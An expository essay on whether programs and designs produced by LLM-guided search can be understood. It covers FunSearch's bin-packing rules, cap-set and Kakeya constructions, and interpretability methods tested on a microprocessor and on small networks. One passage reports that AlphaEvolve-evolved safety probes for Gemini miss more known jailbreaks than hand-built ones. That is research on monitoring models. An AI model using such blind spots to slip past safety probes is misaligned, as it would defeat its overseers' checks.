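In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the researchers tested how much the language model contributes by replacing it with random edits, tuned so that such edits could reach some of FunSearch's best programs. On a problem whose perfect answer is a set of 3,003 vectors, FunSearch found the full set in two of five runs. With random edits, every run stayed at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs.

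The evaluator scores only a program's outputs, so nothing in the search keeps comments or variable names accurate. A later edit can change a line without updating the comment beside it.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions because it uses stronger language models. Users can also put advice in the prompt. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve fell well short of a known result until the researchers told it that a construction of that size was possible. It then improved at once and eventually found several such constructions. Someone with only the finished programs could not tell that the search had received this hint.

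### What c12 does

In online bin packing, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. BestFit, a standard rule, puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. WorstFit puts it in the emptiest bin already in use, and FirstFit puts it in the first bin with room.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analysed the best rules that FunSearch had found for two kinds of items. The one they call c12 is for bins that hold 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It works out the gap that the item would leave in each bin and looks up a priority:

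| Gap | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–18 | 0.98 |
| 19–20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and no item is larger than 100, so an empty bin always has a gap of at least 50 and a priority of 0.99. A bin with a gap between 8 and 21 has a lower priority, so it is never chosen. The exact values in the six branches for these gaps therefore make no difference, even though they look like careful distinctions.

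Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the six branches can be deleted. Removing all five has no effect because the remaining branch, for gaps up to 21, then covers every gap from 8 upwards and gives it a priority of 0.98, which is still lower than an empty bin's. If that branch were deleted too, gaps from 8 to 21 would get a priority of 0.99, and c12 would start to accept them.

c12 puts an item in a bin where it would leave a gap of 7 or less if it can, and otherwise in the first bin where it would leave a gap of 22 or more. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so nothing can fill a smaller gap. Suppose a bin has 60 left and an item of size 50 arrives. If BestFit puts it there, the remaining 10 is wasted. c12 keeps the bin for an item between 53 and 60, which fills or nearly fills it, or one of at most 38, which leaves room for another.

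Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed part of this, namely that several of their rules use the fullest bins only when the fit is very tight. Herrmann and Pallez tested the whole account by writing a simpler program that applies BestFit to gaps below 7 and FirstFit to gaps above 21. On 1,000 sets of 500 items, it used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and differed by one bin in the rest. Both programs used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit on average.

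### Where reading c14 stopped helping

FunSearch evolved the rule called c14 for bins that hold 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution. These sizes cluster around 40, and only about 8% of them are below 20. The code, which Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, reproduce in full, is only a few lines long. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with space $b$ left, it first calculates

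$$f = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3},$$

where $c$ is the capacity of an empty bin. It then makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

The steps before the final subtraction are easy to follow. Over nearly the whole range, $f$ falls as the free space grows, so after the change of sign, emptier bins have higher scores. If the item fills a bin exactly, the rule chooses that bin because its score is positive. Otherwise the item goes into a new bin. Without the subtraction, this would be a terrible rule, since two items would share a bin only if the second filled it exactly. The subtraction must therefore be what makes c14 useful.

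But the subtraction also makes the program hard to understand. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 40 left and another has 70. The table shows the final scores for both orders of the bins.

| Order in the list | Bin with 40 left | Bin with 70 left | New bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 70, new | −122 | 86 | 24 | Bin with 70 left |
| 70, 40, new | −86 | −36 | 110 | New bin |

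c14 opens a new bin in one case but not in the other, even though the item and the bins are the same. A bin is more likely to be chosen if it comes after a fairly full one, which has nothing to do with how well the item fits. A reader can work out any single decision by hand but can't tell from the code what the combined effect of these decisions will be over thousands of items.

Herrmann and Pallez therefore turned to experiments. Because the formula favours nearly empty bins, they compared c14 with WorstFit on each of 50,000 items. When both put an item in a bin already in use, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would not have.

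The researchers then looked only at those disagreements and measured the gap that WorstFit's choice would have left, which was typically below about 20. So c14 behaves as if it had a threshold of about 20, although no such number appears in its code.

They concluded that c14 takes an exact fit if there is one, otherwise applies WorstFit to bins with a gap of more than 20, and opens a new bin if there are none. They warn that its actual behaviour differs noticeably from this description. The second row of the table is an example, since the bin with 70 left would have had a gap of 40. They also ran several sets of experiments and published only the successful ones, so the description needed a separate test.

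### A rule with two thresholds

Since c12 and c14 both seem to avoid middling gaps, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a rule that does only that. It has two thresholds, $a$ and $b$:

1. If any bin would have a gap of at most $a$, use the one with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, apply FirstFit, WorstFit or BestFit to the bins whose gap is above $b$.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

The versions are called ab-FirstFit, ab-WorstFit and ab-BestFit. The table gives the best version for each kind of item and the average saving in bins.

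| Items | Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Saving over evolved rule | Saving over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely sizes, 20–100 | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull sizes | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

Herrmann and Pallez tuned $a$ and $b$ separately for each kind of item, which took minutes on a laptop. Several nearby pairs of values do almost as well.

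A saving of 0.12% hardly matters in practice. More importantly, a rule with two numbers can replace c14 without any loss, so avoiding middling gaps is enough to match c14's performance. Since c14 makes some different choices, it may get part of its advantage in another way. One could check whether the sets of items on which c14 does unusually badly are also hard for ab-WorstFit. In each of ten separate runs on Weibull items, FunSearch found a rule that did better than BestFit, and one could use the same item-by-item comparison to check whether these rules all have a threshold.

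The explanation also implies that the rule should fail when many items are small, because small items could fill the gaps it avoids. It should also fail when there are few items, because the bins it keeps open for later items may never be filled. Herrmann and Pallez found that BestFit does better than c12 when there are fewer than 90 items. They also point out that if every item is smaller than $b$, the two-threshold rule can use up to $c/(c-b)$ times as many bins as necessary. With a capacity of 100 and $b = 21$, that is up to about 27% more bins than necessary.

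Sim and colleagues had already shown that the evolved rules generalise poorly. They tested ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. BestFit came first overall and c12 second, while c14 used the most excess bins on every collection.

c12's second place is probably less impressive than it seems. Its limits of 7 and 21 are fixed numbers, but in most of the collections the bins hold 1,000 or more, in some cases over a million. Gaps of 21 or less are then rare, so nearly every bin gets the same priority of 0.99, and c12 picks the first one, exactly as FirstFit would. It may have done well because its evolved part was almost never active. c14 mostly behaves like WorstFit, which did not come first on any collection, and it opens extra bins as well.

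### Readable code and understandable code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues present interpretability as one of FunSearch's main advantages. They say that programs tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions, such as a long list of vectors, and easier to check and deploy than neural networks.

Herrmann and Pallez set a higher standard, calling a method interpretable if people can predict its results correctly and efficiently. They ask whether anyone reading one of these programs would have predicted that it does better than BestFit, and for c14 they answer no. They add that they would have analyzed a black box in the same way.

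That last point seems slightly overstated. They say they compared c14 with WorstFit because the formula favours nearly empty bins, so the idea for the experiment that worked came from the code. They concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs. They also accept that their study fits the process the FunSearch researchers envisaged, in which people examine the system's output.

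Some code also yields more to algebra than Herrmann and Pallez suggest. They examined a rule from EoH, a related system by Fei Liu and colleagues, and found it hard to explain. The rule combines exponentials, a square root and a special case. But for items between 25 and 50 in bins that hold 100, the special case never applies, and the exponential part is close to zero for any gap of 3 or more. What remains of the score for a gap $g$, apart from a constant, is

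$$\frac{s\sqrt{g}}{s+g}.$$

This is largest when $g = s$, so the rule likes to leave room for another item of the same size. An empty bin has the same score as a bin with a gap of

$$g = \frac{s^2}{100-s},$$

which is about 13 for an item of size 30 and about 27 for an item of size 40. Below that, the rule opens a new bin, unless the gap is 0 or 1, when the exponential part makes the score very high. So this rule has two thresholds as well, but the upper one depends on the size of the item. The same approach doesn't work for c14, because there the score of a bin also depends on its neighbour.

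The EoH program also shows that comments in evolved code can be wrong. One line adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the gap is more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. The comment describes this as a term "to penalize large bins", but the program picks the bin with the highest score, so the line favours bins with a lot of space.

Making programs shorter doesn't necessarily make them clearer either. FunSearch favours short programs, yet c14 is much shorter than c12 and much harder to understand. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve write programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. They scored each program for accuracy and for simplicity, which they measured by Halstead effort. This measure uses the number and variety of a program's symbols to estimate how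 long the program takes to understand. It doesn't capture how the symbols interact, which is what makes c14 hard to understand. Wang and colleagues also warn that a program that predicts a player's moves may not match the causes of those moves.

Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, called the excitement about FunSearch's results unwarranted. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on packing items from these distributions, so beating BestFit on them did not solve an established open problem. FunSearch's results in pure mathematics are stronger in this respect, and reading the code also helped more there.

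### Symmetry in a cap set program

A cap set is a collection of vectors with $n$ entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to $n = 6$.

FunSearch evolved a function that gives every vector a priority. The skeleton adds vectors in order of priority, skipping any that would break the cap-set rule. For $n = 8$, four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program and noticed that a vector's priority depends on whether it has the same entry at equal distances from its two ends. They used this mirror symmetry to simplify the program by hand into an explicit construction. A list of the 512 vectors would contain the same pattern, but people would have to think to look for it.

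They learned even more from a program that builds an admissible set, a collection of vectors that shows how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a full-size admissible set of 792 vectors, each with 12 entries. The program handles the entries in four groups of three, with positions 0, 4 and 8 in one group, 1, 5 and 9 in the next, and so on. This suggested that rotating the entries within a group might leave the set unchanged, and the researchers confirmed that it does. So if the set contains a vector, it also contains every vector that such rotations produce from it, up to $3^4 = 81$ in all.

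The researchers then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. FunSearch found a full set of 3,003 vectors with 15 entries each, which it had failed to find without the restriction. This is good evidence that they had understood something useful about the smaller set, because the symmetry helped them solve a harder problem.

The symmetry is also a clue to how the search behaves. According to the supplement, three of five runs found a full set of 792 vectors, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. If the runs had picked full sets at random, the chance of all three being symmetric would be below one in a million. The bias toward symmetry could come from the way the language model writes code, from FunSearch's bias toward short programs, or from the skeleton. Running the search with random edits on this smaller problem and checking whether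 the sets it finds are symmetric could help separate these explanations.

### From a program to a formula

Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In "generalizer mode", they asked for one program that works for every size of a problem and scored it on many sizes. They got interpretable programs more easily when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes.

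One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets. Let $p$ be a prime number, and consider all points whose three coordinates are whole numbers modulo $p$. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set whose main piece consists of the points

$$\left(x,\;\; \frac{q_1+q_2}{2} - x^2 - \frac{p-1}{4},\;\; \frac{q_1-q_2}{2}\right),$$

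where $x$ can be any number modulo $p$, while $q_1$ and $q_2$ have to be squares. There are $(p+1)/2$ squares modulo $p$, including zero, so this piece has $p(p+1)^2/4$ points. Two smaller pieces fill in part of the plane where $x = 0$, and the whole set has

$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

points. If $p = 5$, the main piece has 45 points and the others add 8, so the set contains 53 of the 125 points.

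An AI system called Deep Think derived the formula and a proof that the construction works. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. Another system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into one that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. The new set improves only slightly on the best one known before, but the explanation covers every prime of this kind and doesn't require knowing how the search found the set.

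This procedure no longer worked in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof couldn't handle, and there was no exact formula to check against the sizes, so the researchers had to verify the proof by hand. They also recognised most of the construction, which matched a published one up to simple changes of variable, except in one three-dimensional part of the space. They had not given AlphaEvolve the paper with the published construction, though the language model may have learned from it in training.

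People contributed more to a related problem, on Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces of high degree, which were hard to analyse even with Deep Think. The researchers simplified it by hand, using surfaces of lower degree and a probabilistic argument, and the result was better than any previously known construction. They got a useful idea from the evolved construction without having to understand it fully. Their simplified version did better than the evolved one but may work differently.

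### Programs that search for the answer

For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in search mode, where each evolved program searches for a construction instead of describing one directly. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and AlphaEvolve scores it by the best result it reaches. This makes good use of an expensive language model, because a single new program can try millions of constructions.

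These programs explain much less. Georgiev and colleagues say the programs are hard to interpret, and the final construction often comes from a chain of them, each suited to a different stage. Even a clear search procedure would mainly explain how to find the construction, not necessarily why it is good, just as understanding FunSearch doesn't explain c14.

The construction can still be studied. In work on the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, a construction that AlphaEvolve found in search mode gave Tao the idea for a separate paper. An analyst who wants to understand such a result should probably start with the construction and set the program aside.

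### A familiar idea in two evolved probes

Language models can also evolve programs that define and train a small network, which raises the same difficulties as architecture search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the internal activity of a language model as it processes a request.

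They gave AlphaEvolve an attention probe to start from. This probe calculates a value at every token (a word or piece of a word) and takes a weighted average. A few harmful words in a very long text can get lost in the average. The researchers had also designed a probe called MultiMax, which avoids this by using only the highest value. In outline, with $v_h$ and $y_j$ as vectors for part $h$ of the probe and token $j$, its score is

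$$\sum_h \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. Kramár and colleagues examined two of the best, one from early in the run and one from the end, and found the idea behind MultiMax in both. The early one is MultiMax with a learned weight for each part. The late one also uses the lowest values, along with gates and extra penalties during training. The table compares them with the starting probe and with the researchers' own MultiMax. The overall error is a weighted average, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests.

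| Probe | Overall test error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless texts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (start) | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 2.87% | 7.79% | 1.11% | 42.28% |
| AlphaEvolve, late | 2.53% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 11.28% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.17% |

Missed long attacks fell sharply, as one would expect from taking a maximum. But MultiMax on its own has a higher overall error than the starting probe, so finding this familiar idea in an evolved program doesn't fully explain the program's score. The early program's learned weights may account for the difference, although MultiMax's results vary a lot between training runs. Training the researchers' MultiMax many times with and without those weights would test this.

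The evolved probes miss more jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The search did not select against this because its score did not include jailbreaks.

The gains on test data were also smaller than expected from the scores during the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to noise from the random starting weights. Such noise is a risk in any search with so many candidates, as with ASI-ARCH. They reduced it by training each design several times, but an analyst who doesn't know how noisy the scores were might look for a mechanism behind an improvement that was partly luck.

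Late in the run, the best programs also gained comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues trace these to a prompt that asked the language model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. An analyst who hadn't seen that prompt might take the comments for a description of how the probe works.

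## Tests on systems whose workings are known

A wrong explanation of a design produced by search can go uncorrected for a long time, because nobody has a correct explanation to check it against. One way to find out how far to trust a method of interpretation is to use it on a system that people already understand, then check its answers against what they know independently of the method.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

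Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The chip powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough to run games in simulation. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten simulated seconds each, with nobody playing, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

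Any student of computer engineering can explain what the chip does. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out. One of these circuits does arithmetic with adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce a description like this.

They began with ablation, forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

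| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| All three games start | 1,565 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The chip's transistors belong to adders and similar circuits that any program can use, so none is specialised for Donkey Kong. If only one of the games happens to need a certain instruction before its first frame, breaking that instruction will stop only that game. The result depends on which programs the experimenters chose, and Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading". A neuroscientist who found 186 cells each essential to a single behaviour might well conclude that they were specialised for it.

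The method of disabling the transistors may also have affected the counts. Forcing a transistor on is a form of clamping, and a transistor stuck on can send false signals to circuits that would have worked without it. Forcing the transistors off might have produced different counts.

Next they analysed the wiring, using a statistical method to sort the transistors in one region into types by their connections, as researchers do with neurons. The method separated transistors that store data in time with the clock from those that mostly invert signals, and identified another group that controls three of the chip's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. These groups reflect real differences in function, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how it executes an instruction. The complete wiring diagram was still necessary for simulating the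 chip.

### Patterns of activity that misled

With the simulator, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment, which no one can do with the neurons of a human brain. They counted a transistor's switch from off to on as the equivalent of a nerve impulse. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. In a brain, this would suggest that the cells process brightness. But the five transistors they present as examples have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and the relation probably arose because the games go through stages that differ in both brightness and transistor activity.

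They also averaged the activity within regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner does. The averages contained rhythms that differed between regions and looked quite like brain recordings. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, and their frequencies reveal little about how information flows.

To look for that flow directly, they used Granger causality, which tests whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past together than from its own past alone. (Transfer entropy rests on the same idea.) This method did somewhat better, correctly indicating that the instruction decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, where results of arithmetic go. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder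 that work independently. Nobody could have told the correct results from the wrong ones without already knowing how the processor works.

The last method compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six underlying signals, which Jonas and Kording compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the line that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and this line are important parts of the chip, but an analyst would have had no list of known signals to compare the six with, and even after finding these parts would still not know that the chip executes instructions.

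### Whether the test was fair

Neuroscientists disagreed about how to interpret these findings. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports objections from Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute. He points out that brains evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications, and that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. A chip's software is also separate from its hardware.

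The first two differences give little reason to expect the methods to work better on searched designs. Spare parts make single ablations less informative, as in the doubling program, and a chip that engineers divided into modules should be easier to analyse than one produced by search. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to think the methods would work better on a brain.

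The point about software seems stronger to me than the others, because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, and you couldn't find them by studying the transistors alone.

Most designs produced by search don't have this problem. The tone discriminator, for example, runs no program, so its search rewarded the behaviour of the circuit itself.

Jonas and Kording concede that the games were poor experiments. Starting a game involves many kinds of computation, and they suggest that the ablations would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They expect that researchers may later run simpler, custom-written code on the processor, but note that biologists can't yet do the equivalent with an animal. Analysts of designs produced by search can usually choose their tests, as Beer did when he showed his agent diamonds with missing corners.

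Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes a more promising procedure. An analyst could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, do the same with a handful of transistors to identify the logic gates, and then set the states of a larger circuit and observe its output. This would probably work on the 6502, but the analyst would need to know where each module begins and ends. Benster raises how to find these boundaries as an open question about brains, and it is also unresolved for evolved circuits.

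Another reply, from Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University in Communications of the ACM, is that one group's failure is weak evidence about what a whole field can achieve in decades with specialised tools and theories. He agrees that more data alone won't solve the problem. Jonas and Kording similarly concede that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

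### An evolved network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, mentioned earlier in connection with Shapley values, is a useful test case alongside the chip because an evolutionary algorithm produced its wiring. The network scores 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced neuron 0, along with all 11 of its connections, the score hardly changed. But cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single ablation. Their later analysis indicates that the neuron inhibits itself through this loop. Without it, the neuron presumably sends misleading signals to the rest of the network, whereas a silenced neuron sends none. An analyst who removed only whole neurons, one at a time, would have judged neuron 0 unimportant, although it ranked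 as the most important when the researchers removed neurons in combination.

Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the network as a ground-truth model. They had complete access to it, but nobody knew beforehand what neuron 0 was for. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds of ablation disagree, without providing an independent answer about what the neuron does. An independent answer requires a network in which someone has built the mechanism.

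### Compiling a known program into a network

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer. The code is written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. A researcher can write a program, such as one that counts how often each letter occurs, compile it, and give the weights to somebody else to analyse. The analysis can then be checked against the program.

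*Tracr* also proposes using compiled components in a partial rebuild test. An analyst who thinks that one component of an ordinary network performs a certain calculation would replace it with a compiled component that does exactly that, then check whether the network still works.

The drawback is that compiled networks are unlike trained ones, so a method could do well on their tidy weights and fail on a trained network. *Tracr* acknowledges limits in efficiency, realism and what the language can express, and says that anyone is unlikely ever to compile a full language model.

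### Activation patching

Most methods for finding mechanisms in neural networks build on activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network's parts produce as it processes an input. Patching replaces a part's activation with the one it produced on a different input.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and have different answers. A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer becomes "John".
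2. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
3. Run the second sentence again, but give one part the activation it had on the first.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the first answer.

If $y$ is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the part's effect is

$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{second}}}{y_{\text{first}} - y_{\text{second}}}.$$

With preferences of 4 on the first sentence, −4 on the second and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

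Patching has an advantage over clamping, because the part receives a value that it really takes on a similar input instead of an arbitrary constant. It also works in both directions. One can put a part's correct activation into a run that gives the wrong answer, or its wrong activation into a run that gives the right one. For two parts A and B, the results differ according to how they work together:

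| How A and B work | Correct A in a wrong run | Wrong A in a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |
| Both are necessary | No effect | Destroys the answer |
| Neither matters | No effect | No effect |

An experiment in only one direction would therefore miss either the spare parts or the essential ones.

An automatic method called ACDC applies patching to a network's connections. It works backwards from the output, replaces the signal on one connection at a time with its value from another input, and leaves the replacement in place if the output barely changes. The connections that keep their original signals form the circuit. The procedure is similar to how Thompson's program clamped the cells of his chip, and in both cases the result depends on the order of the tests.

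ACDC needs a new run for every connection. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once, multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate can be badly wrong. If an activation $a$ changes from 0 to 4 and the output is the smaller of $a$ and 1, the true effect is 1. The slope is 1 at the start, which gives an estimate of 4, and 0 at the end, which gives an estimate of 0. A variant with integrated gradients averages the slope between the start and the end. Here the average is ¼, which gives the correct estimate of ¼ × 4 = 1.

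### Causal abstraction

Patching shows which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. An analyst can investigate what they compute by writing down a candidate algorithm and testing whether the network's internal states correspond to the algorithm's variables. Researchers call this causal abstraction, and its basic experiment is the interchange intervention.

Suppose an analyst hypothesizes that a network that adds three numbers first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. To test this, the analyst picks a place in the network that might hold $S$ and runs the network on (4, 4, 7), where $S$ is 8. The analyst then copies the activation at that place into a run on (1, 2, 3), which would otherwise output 6. If the hypothesis is right and the place holds $S$, the output should be 8 + 3 = 11. If the place holds $b + c$ instead, the output will be 1 + 11 = 12. Repeating this over many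 pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of cases in which the network's output matches the hypothesized algorithm's.

A variable may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $n_1 = S + 2c$, another holds $n_2 = 2S - c$, and later layers compute the answer as $(3n_1 + n_2)/5$. The neurons' values are (9, 3) in the first run and (22, 9) in the second. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives an output of 13.8, and copying only the second neuron's value gives 7.2. But the combination $n_1 + 2n_2$ always equals $5S$. Setting it to 40, its value in the second run, while leaving $2n_1 - n_2$ at 15 changes the neurons to (14, 13). The output is then 11, which is correct for $S = 8$ and $c = 3$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust such combinations until the interventions have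 the predicted effects.

Interchange interventions can also serve as a training target. *InterpBench* (2024) presents 86 transformers with known circuits. Each was trained until swapping activations inside the intended circuit had the same effects as the corresponding swaps in a known algorithm, and swapping activations outside it had no effect. Because their weights come from training, these networks are more realistic than compiled ones.

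On these networks, ACDC found the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns what parts to switch off. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of attribution patching with integrated gradients. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails here won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models either. That is reasonable, but success here is much weaker evidence about those models than failure is, because the training forced each circuit to be separate from the rest of the network.

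### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike DAS, sparse autoencoders are supposed to work without a hypothesis about which variable to look for. They address the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network represents more features than it has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then to reconstruct $x$ from them:

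$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The analyst then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, guesses what it represents, and checks the guess by changing the feature and watching the output.

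Two neurons can carry three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only the first is active, with strength 1, the activations lie along its direction. Projecting them onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns this into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are both active with strength 1, the same calculation gives ½, ½ and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. Training would search for a better compromise, but the example shows why the method depends on few features being active at once.

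The bigger question is whether the features the method finds are the ones the network uses. Its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and doesn't include the network's task.

### Scores on language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on four tasks and five models. Its Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. Ordinary language models have no planted mechanism to recover, so the benchmark relies on interventions. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, a circuit's score depends on how well it preserves the model's behaviour at a range of sizes. A variable's score depends on whether changing it inside the model alters the answer as the proposed algorithm predicts.

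Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching, related methods, and methods that learn a mask over the network's connections were best at finding circuits. Subnetwork probing, which also learns a mask, did poorly on *InterpBench*, so when one version of a method fails a test, another version may still pass a different test. DAS was best at finding variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons.

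This result is disappointing for anyone trying to interpret a searched design, because DAS works only once somebody has proposed a variable. Sparse autoencoders, which need no such proposal, gave no advantage over not using them. The comparison isn't entirely even, since DAS trains on the kind of intervention the benchmark scores, and sparse autoencoders may still be useful for generating hypotheses. But Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their adders, which they could have found only by knowing to look for them.

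The entrants in the competition improved on some of these methods. For circuits, it helped to combine several methods and ignore parts whose contributions were unstable. For variables, the gains came from replacing linear combinations of neurons with more flexible nonlinear ones. However, a sufficiently complicated function of a network's activations can calculate a variable that the network never calculated, so the high score may partly reflect the function's own calculations. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would give some idea of how much the function contributes.

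### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Using any of these scores means assuming that a network has only one mechanism to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

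They first looked for circuits by removing every possible set of neurons and connections, and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate that were consistent with its activations. The circuits had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

They then started instead with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' variables passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, even after leaving out those that were part of a larger match.

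One neuron can have two labels. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, ½ when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If the threshold for counting an activation as 1 is between 0 and ½, the neuron is an OR gate, and if it is between ½ and 1, the neuron is an AND gate. Either label may be acceptable if the later neurons can be labelled to fit. It would be better to say that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, but the study allowed only labels with two values. This restriction may account for some of the 45,543 interpretations. It doesn't account for the 85 circuits, though many of those probably overlap a good deal.

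Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation. A network that had learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

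There were fewer explanations when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, so getting the right outputs is not a demanding test of a circuit. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to Jonas and Kording, makes the general point that reproducing a system's outputs preserves the function it computes but not how it does so. The interchange interventions are stricter because they also test internal states, but they still left 159 matches.

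### Whether one explanation is needed

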